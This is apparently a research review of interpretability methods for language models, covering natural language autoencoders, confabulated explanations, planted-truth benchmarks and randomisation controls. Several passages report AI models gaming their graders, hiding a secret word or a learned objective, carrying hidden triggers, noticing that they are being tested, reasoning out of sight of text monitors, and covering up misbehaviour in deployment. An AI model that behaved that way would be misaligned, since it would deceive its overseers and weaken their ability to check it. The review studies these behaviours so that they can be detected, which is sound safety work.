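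*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that true information can also fail to improve the score. Let the activation be an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down with equal chance. With no text, the reconstructor can do no better than guess one direction, such as "right". Its squared error is then 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. A text that truthfully narrows the choice to "right or left" rules out half the possibilities, but a guess of "right" now has an error of 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. In general, if $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the text, the lowest possible error is $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, so information that leaves $\mu$ unchanged does not improve the verbalizer's score.

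Steering is the best evidence on the other side. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

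Perhaps the edit simply made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained no instruction to give one. The set-up is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

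Šekrst and Geld reply that each edited word only selects a different region of activation space. The experiment connects the state to the choice of number, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. They make the same point about evaluation awareness, since a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond to all the same manipulations.

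Šekrst and Geld are right that the experiments leave these readings open. Still, "the model plans to rhyme with rabbit" is a claim about what the state does, and the steering could have refuted it. The evidence for the claim comes from the steering, not from the NLA's reconstruction score. Opus's behaviour didn't change when the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, and the score would have been the same whichever of these tests worked. The objection therefore holds against using the score to test explanations, but it is much weaker against an explanation that someone has also tested directly. Šekrst and Geld recommend editing a clause and steering with the result as an easy way to do this.

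### How much a reader can rely on

Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Chalnev generated a description of each of 1,000 activations from a small Qwen model, turned it back into an activation and looked for the nearest of the 1,000 originals. The nearest was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers, and the descriptions often got details wrong. Where the text had Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

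Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use an explanation to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Each true account was ranked against either accounts of other conversations or close alternatives that changed one or two of its claims. A gain of 0% means doing no better than with an unrelated explanation, and 100% means always ranking the true account first. For Qwen2.5-7B, the explanations and activations gave gains of 58–74% when the alternatives came from other conversations. With close alternatives, a language model judge reading the explanation gained only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

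Lek and colleagues found the same combination in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They gave a language model only the explanation and asked it to choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates. They also checked each claim in the explanation against the text.

| NLA for | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
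| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

These percentages need careful interpretation, because a claim can lack support in the text and still be right about the model. The Russian explanations, for example, had no support in the prompt. But many of the claims are simply made up. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three different names, all wrong.

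Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, even though deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Their fix, Flow-NLA, rewards a text for narrowing down the possible activations rather than for producing one good guess. It kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

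Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For the released Qwen NLA, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made it noticeably worse when changed. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

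Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories built from templates, so the true content of each activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor made far less use of this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of codes in their NLAs, since shuffling the text, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in Gemma's NLA but not in Qwen's.

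The title of Dingeto's paper refers to a different solution, training the explained model so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In the template stories, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On a real model, Pythia-160M, they were correct only 44–46% of the time, though a probe could reliably flag the false claims. The solution works only for facts chosen in advance.

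### One verbalizer for many models

An NLA takes two full language models and a lot of computing, so researchers have tried to reuse one NLA across several models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA explains nearly as much variance in a lightly fine-tuned copy of its model as in the original. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one shared verbalizer for the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with a small adapter for each model.

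*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) left the released Qwen NLA unchanged and translated other models' activations into Qwen's format. A classifier trained to recognise behaviours from the NLA's descriptions of Qwen was 95.3% accurate on Qwen and, without retraining, 84.9–94.4% accurate on the other models.

The most likely reason for this success is that different models represent the gist of a text in similar ways. But a verbalizer is also a capable language model and could fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Chalnev points out that a verbalizer that guesses the original text from the activation can then draw conclusions from that text and report them, even though the activation never contained them. Something similar happens with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applied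 them to Chinese models on censored topics and found that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers. So if a shared verbalizer gives similar descriptions of two models, the similarity may come from the verbalizer rather than the models.

### Tests closer to an audit

Most evaluations of NLAs use questions about the text the model was reading, which an auditor could answer by looking at that text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed tasks that require more than the text.

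One task tests for knowledge that the model has but can't report. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone, so the advantage may not hold for every model.

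Another task is to explain why the model made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. They removed the misleading mark to see whether it had changed Qwen's answer, and asked a judge to determine from the NLA's description whether it had. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps.

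All their scores rose during those first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs got better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, but worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer or the period of a book, even as the reconstructions kept improving. This is probably because a limited text has no room for information that contributes little to the reconstruction. For the misleading marks, Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's results on a similar task, with different models and a different set-up, suggest instead that the explanations may leave out information that the activations contain. In that experiment, a simple linear probe could tell from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never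 mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method. Their verbalizer reads activations from many layers and earlier positions, and a short final stage of training rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied that reward throughout training, the text predictably became vague and full of hedges, since vague claims are less likely to be false.

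### Does English lack the words?

The failures so far don't show that English is too limited to express what the model computes. English has words for "a hint caused this answer" and for the names of performers. In Chalnev's arithmetic test, the descriptions of problems like 4 × 7 mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. A linear probe on the same activations found the first digit of the answer every time on problems of medium difficulty. The descriptions' accuracy at identifying a text's language also rose from about chance to roughly 80% when Chalnev added other languages to the training data. These are estimation errors, because a better explanation existed in English and the verbalizer didn't find it.

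Other things are harder to put into a few sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently describe the geometry of representations, how they combine across layers, or the algorithm a model follows. English can describe a rotation around a circle, as this report has done, but only after someone has found the circle by comparing many activations. A verbalizer that reads one activation at a time can't make that comparison.

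In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people can't understand AI with their existing vocabulary. Human words mark the distinctions that matter to humans, and a model trained on different data for a different purpose may make different distinctions. If we describe one of its concepts with our nearest word, we read our own meaning into it. They proposed instead coining new words that are specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse in other contexts.

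Their experiments add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word, using examples of the responses the word should produce. One such word let users control response length, and another produced more varied answers. Later that year, Hewitt and others asked models to define words they had learned this way. To check a definition, they replaced the new word in the prompt with its definition and measured whether the model still behaved as intended. This is the sort of intervention Šekrst and Geld want, because a fluent definition that didn't change the behaviour would fail the test. Some definitions worked for the model but would puzzle a person. One model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant very short answers, and asking for a "lack" answer did produce shorter ones.

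These experiments show that people can give a model a new word. They are weaker evidence that English needs new words, because English can already express length and variety, which the researchers chose because they are easy to measure.

The best evidence for concepts without names comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept the directions that a weaker network could learn from examples and that were poorly represented in human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other such puzzles, and all did better on a new set.

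The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without verbal definitions of the concepts. There were only four players, and all of them went through the same stages, so some of the gain could be from practice. But if the result holds, sentences were not the best way to teach AlphaZero's concepts, at least until someone coined terms for them. Even then, readers would still need examples to learn what the terms refer to.

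### Functions and secrets that a sentence can state

Planted tests of English explanations have mostly avoided this difficulty. FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built in 2023, contains more than 2,000 generated functions on numbers, words and strings of letters. The method being tested can't see inside a function, so it chooses inputs, observes the outputs, and has to describe the function in English and in code. A function might add 3 to every number except those between 10 and 20, where it does something else.

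GPT-4 did best of the models tested, but it still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. It tended to get the overall behaviour right and miss the exceptions. Since the researchers generated each function from a short recipe, a short correct description always existed, and GPT-4's failures came from not finding it. The test doesn't measure how well models describe functions that have no short description.

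Other planted tests use model organisms with a hidden behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its responses, then gave it to four teams of auditors. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave a similar task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

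Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the same task for NLAs. Their model had been trained on invented research describing 52 biases of grading systems, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and had learned to act on most of them. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs didn't help. However, the researchers had built the verbalizer from the altered model, so it had been trained on the invented research too, and some of its explanations may have come from that training rather than from the activation. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

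*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test without that weakness. Twelve models had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it, and the verbalizers came from the original models, which had not learned a secret word. The explanations still contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions. The three models built from the same original received identical prompts, so the prompts couldn't have revealed the word.

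A sentence can state everything planted in these tests, so they favour methods that produce sentences. The tests are still useful, because a sentence can also state many of the risks that auditors most want to find, such as that the model is flattering its grader, knows it is being tested, or has invented a record and is hiding that it did so. A method that can't find "the secret word is moon" is unlikely to find those. The low success rates are also informative, because they can't be due to English lacking the words for what was planted.

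The tests miss two kinds of problem. One is a danger that nobody has a concept for, because no auditor could plant it and no grader could mark it as found. The other is a behaviour that people can describe easily but the verbalizer can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers, which are words or phrases that switch on a planted behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger, even when researchers can detect it by examining the network directly.

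## How to detect a mismatch and design fairer tests

Planted tests can expose a mismatch because researchers already know what the model computes. They don't know this for a real model, so they have to change the explanation language, the inputs or the network and see how the error changes.

### Enlarge the language

For this check, a researcher needs a series of explanation languages, each containing the one before, and test inputs that played no part in the fitting. Suppose a network receives 20 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and computes

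$$f = 2x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The researcher doesn't know this formula and starts with one score per input. A fit to 1,000 random inputs has a squared error of about 2.04 on new inputs, and a fit to 10,000 has an error of about 2.00. More data has almost stopped helping, so nearly all of the remaining error is residual error. The next step is to allow larger terms, with enough data for each fit to level off:

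| Largest terms allowed | Number of scores | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 20 | 33% |
| Pairs | 210 | 17% |
| Triples | 1,350 | 17% |
| Groups of four | 6,195 | 0% |

The drop in error from 33% to 17% shows that single scores couldn't express what the network computes. But triples bring no improvement over pairs, and a researcher who stopped at triples might dismiss the remaining 17% as noise. So a falling error is good evidence of a mismatch, but a flat one is only weak evidence against it. Larger languages also need more data. With 1,000 samples, the fit with triples has more scores than data points, so its error on new inputs could rise even though its language can express more.

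It also helps to know the best score a method could get. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) examined a popular way of finding out what information about words a language model contains. The method tries to predict the properties people associate with a word from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word before any layer has processed it. On 541 concepts, it scored 0.25 out of 1. When they used the property lists themselves as the input, which gave the method the whole answer, it still scored only 0.27. The embeddings' score was therefore close to the highest the method could get, and the paper attributes this low ceiling to how sparse the property lists are.

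### Plot length against accuracy

Researchers can also keep the language fixed, find the most accurate explanation of each length, and plot accuracy against length. If the language suits the network, accuracy rises quickly and then levels off near 100%. A decision tree for a rule about two of 20 bits needs at most four leaves. For the parity of all 20 bits, the best tree with 524,289 leaves, about half as many as the full tree has, is right only 75% of the time. A long, steady climb like this suggests that the explanation lists cases because the language has no short way to state the rule.

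The short explanations on the plot matter most to a human reader. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a few interacting parts.

However, the plot depends on notation. Nguyen's multiplication network looked complicated until he listed the numbers in a different order. So a slow climb is evidence against the vocabulary used, but it isn't evidence that the network is complicated. A slow climb can also result from a poor search that misses short explanations.

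### Test outside the fitting range

This check needs a finished explanation and some inputs and interventions unlike those used to fit it.

1. Freeze the explanation.
2. Write down what it predicts for the new cases before running the network on them.
3. Score familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and interventions separately.
4. If the predictions fail, refit in the same language using both old and new cases, and test again on fresh ones.

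People often skip the last step, refitting the explanation on the test distribution, but it shows whether the error comes from the language or from the fit. Take the product $x_1x_2$ again, with $x_2$ equal to +1 in 95% of the fitting data. The explanation $0.9x_1$ accounts for 81% of the variance there. On balanced inputs its squared error is 1.81, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Refitting on balanced inputs reduces the error only to 1, so the language cannot express the product well. Friedman and colleagues could have used the same step to find out whether four directions were too few for their bracket network or they had picked the wrong four.

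*The Dead Salmons* proves that when some explanation in the language answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out rival explanations but never introduce new ones. However, nobody knows in advance which questions will expose a failure, and spreading a fixed budget over more kinds of question leaves less data on each.

The kind of question a test asks matters, as well as the number of questions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that takes part in recalling two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to do two jobs when judged by the texts that activate it, but it does only one when judged by what it adds to the model's output, which is to promote "John". An automated description based on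 the activating texts didn't mention the name.

### Run the method on randomised networks

Here the researcher needs a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and a way to scramble the network. The steps are to randomise the network $B$ times, run the whole method on each version, including any search or tuning, and count the number $m$ of versions that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

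$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random versions of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one version matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 versions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests needs at least 239 versions to be able to reach the lower threshold.

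What to scramble depends on the question:

| Randomised part | Question |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Every layer, but not the word embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One layer | Does the result depend on that layer? |
| The axes of activation space, by a random rotation | Are the network's own neurons special, or would any directions do? |
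| The labels | Can the method fit arbitrary answers? |

A rotation is a sensible control for claims about neurons but useless for an ordinary linear probe, which works equally well after the rotation. Several of these controls need no more than one extra run of the network.

*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomised ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, because the words themselves carry much of it and random layers pass it on. In the experiment on the locations of places, the share of variance explained fell only from 45% to 38% after the last random layer.

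Abdelhalim and colleagues instead scrambled the answers by shuffling the properties, which lowered the score on the 541 concepts from 0.25 to 0.10. The paper describes the shuffled scores as nearly as high as the real ones, but 0.10 is less than half of 0.25. Still, random numbers scored only 0.01, so much of the 0.10 must come from the layout of the data rather than the meanings of words. The partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are the same kind of control for learned dictionaries.

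An explanation that fails this test is suspect whatever its language. Passing is much less informative about mismatch, because it shows only that training produced something the method responds to. Scores of 0.9 for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$ would easily exceed those from random networks but still describe the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ badly.

### Cross the truths with the methods

A planted test has an advantage over all of these checks because the researcher can choose to plant computations that a method's language cannot express. In a crossed design, the researcher plants computations of several forms, runs methods of several forms on each one, and publishes every result.

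The numbers below are invented. Each is the share of the variance in a network's output that an explanation predicts on new 20-bit strings. The trees have at most 16 leaves and the automata at most ten states. An "m" marks a match, where the language can express the rule exactly.

| Planted rule | Additive scores | Small tree | Small automaton | English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the bits | 0.98 m | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 m |
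| Tree that checks three bits | 0.55 | 0.97 m | 0.35 | 0.85 m |
| Parity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 m | 0.60 m |
| Are the two halves identical? | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 m |

A researcher who saw only the first row would recommend additive scores, one who saw only the second would recommend trees, and one who saw only the third would recommend automata. English text is not the best method in any of those rows, but it is the only one that is much use on the fourth. Averaging each column would hide these differences, and the ranking would then depend on the mix of rules, as it did in the earlier example with methods A and B.

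The low scores also have different causes. The additive method gets zero on parity because no set of single scores could do better, so more data would not help. English can express parity ("the number of ones is odd"), so the 0.60 in the same row must come from a poor search. Because the rules are known, the researcher can calculate the best possible score for every cell and print it beside the actual one. A network trained on planted data may not use the planted rule, so it's worth building the rule into the weights of at least some networks.

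Chanin used a small version of this idea to check metrics for SAEs. Some of his planted tasks test features that the SAE has room to represent. Others test rarer features that it probably doesn't represent, so a good metric should give a low score. A third kind combines features, as a model might when it represents "the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l".

### Depart from the assumed form by degrees

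A table of separate rules shows whether a method fails, but not how quickly. For that, the planted truth can move away from the method's form in small steps:

$$f_\lambda = \sqrt{1-\lambda}\;x_1 + \sqrt{\lambda}\;x_2x_3.$$

The variance is always 1, and the best additive explanation accounts for exactly $1-\lambda$ of it. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and an additive method explains 0.70, then 0.20 of the shortfall comes from the limits of the additive language, and the other 0.10 comes from the method's failure to find the best additive explanation.

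A benchmark could similarly test feature directions by bending its features gradually into arcs and recording where each type of SAE starts to split them up. Suppose activations of length 1 are spread evenly along an arc, and a single direction through the middle has to reconstruct them. It captures 98% of their squared length when the arc covers 30°, 82% at 90° and 50% at 180°. The benchmark's results would still depend on which departure from single directions its designers chose, since a method that handles curved features might fail on features that interact.

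### Score predictions

Many planted tests score an explanation by matching its parts to the planted parts, such as a direction to a direction or a connection to a connection. This only works when the explanation and the planted mechanism have the same form, but a crossed design also needs to compare ones with different forms. Any explanation can instead be scored by how well it helps someone predict the network's behavior.

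Zhong and colleagues did this with their 720 models. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and then predicted other decisions. When the models had learned to give true reasons, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any of the tools. When they gave no reasons or false ones, gradient-based importance scores improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, didn't reliably help.

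The comparison is fair in that every tool faced the same task, but all the planted rules were trees over a few input fields, which gave an advantage to any tool that indicates which fields matter. A score like this also depends on the agent, which may have failed to use a good explanation. The test should include interventions as well as ordinary inputs.

### Let someone else choose the truths

Researchers who know a method well can hardly avoid building test networks whose computations it can find. A fairer test would have people who don't know which methods will compete choose the computations, seal the answers and the scoring rule, and hand over only the networks. Zhong and colleagues went part of the way by drawing their trees at random, but they had chosen to use trees. The 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective blinded the teams looking for the objective rather than the people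 who chose it. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied comes closest to a computation chosen by outsiders. Even outsiders, though, will mostly choose rules that people can describe.

Existing benchmarks contain several of these ingredients, but none of the following has them all:

| Test | Planted truths | Changes their form? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | decision trees | no, only their size | predicted decisions |
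| Carmichael and Scheirer | formulas | yes, by adding interactions | matched contributions |
| Fel and colleagues (2026) | lines, circles, spheres and others | yes | share of each shape rebuilt |
| SynthSAEBench | straight directions | no | matched directions and activity |
| *InterpBench* | circuits | no | matched connections |

FIND, the benchmark of generated functions, covers the widest range of ground truths, and anyone can run its code descriptions on new inputs, but it compared only language models. Sutter and colleagues used a fully crossed design, testing each of two networks against each of two algorithms.

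### What to report

*The Dead Salmons* asks for a short list of disclosures, which a paper can make without any of the notation:

- the behaviour, the inputs and the questions that the explanation covers;
- the explanation language and the measure of error;
- the error that remains, as a sign of whether the language is adequate;
- every explanation that fits equally well, if there are several;
- how much the result changes with other random seeds, data or settings;
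- the comparison with randomised networks;
- what kind of claim the authors are making, and which alternatives they haven't excluded.

A planted test should add the full table of truths and methods, with the matched cells marked.

A small fall in error after someone enlarges a language could easily be noise, and this uncertainty usually gets too little attention. Chanin measured similar noise in the standard SAE metrics by running them five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For the most stable probing test with five entries, two scores had to differ by 0.008 before the difference was reliable. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deletions, they had to differ by 0.083, although the average score was only 0.094. When he trained four similar kinds of SAE three times each, on several metrics a different kind scored best each time.

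These rules are for testing claims. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses in the first place.

### Realists, pragmatists and better tools

Researchers disagree about how much a mismatch matters. Realists think that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. They therefore consider an explanation language a failure if it can't express that algorithm, even if its explanations are useful. *The Dead Salmons* replies that a realist still needs evidence that singles out one algorithm. The tiny XOR network shows how hard this can be, since it has tens of thousands of interpretations. This is a strong objection to claims that the algorithm has been found, but it doesn't show that no such algorithm exists.

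In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the tools, arguing that the field gave up too early on a network's own neurons and turned to learned dictionaries for no good reason. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they understood almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, but warns that this figure depends on where one sets the thresholds and presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

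Two later studies support parts of the argument. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

The reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure may be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because one can label a neuron without knowing what the network does with it. For example, labels for every neuron in a modular addition network could still leave out the circle the network uses to add.

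The checks above apply to neurons as much as to any other vocabulary. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, but argues that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the prompts. A small average increase could hide large errors on rare inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

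Pragmatists accept an explanation language that fits badly if it lets them predict or control what they care about. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks. The team advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says one influence on the change was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested.

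Testing explanations on a concrete task is a good defence against ones that merely sound right. But the task needs the same controls as any other test, because a randomised network or a simpler method might do just as well on it. Success also shows only that an explanation works on the cases in the task, so a pragmatist still has to worry about the range of inputs.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar choice. For years it mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is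 much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real systems, sometimes trying to cover it up, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved practical enough for monitors that Anthropic already uses. This is a judgement about priorities and doesn't settle whether a complete account is possible. The monitors also aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Investigators can check an alarm by other means, but when a monitor raises none, they can't tell whether the model is behaving well or doing something the monitor can't express.
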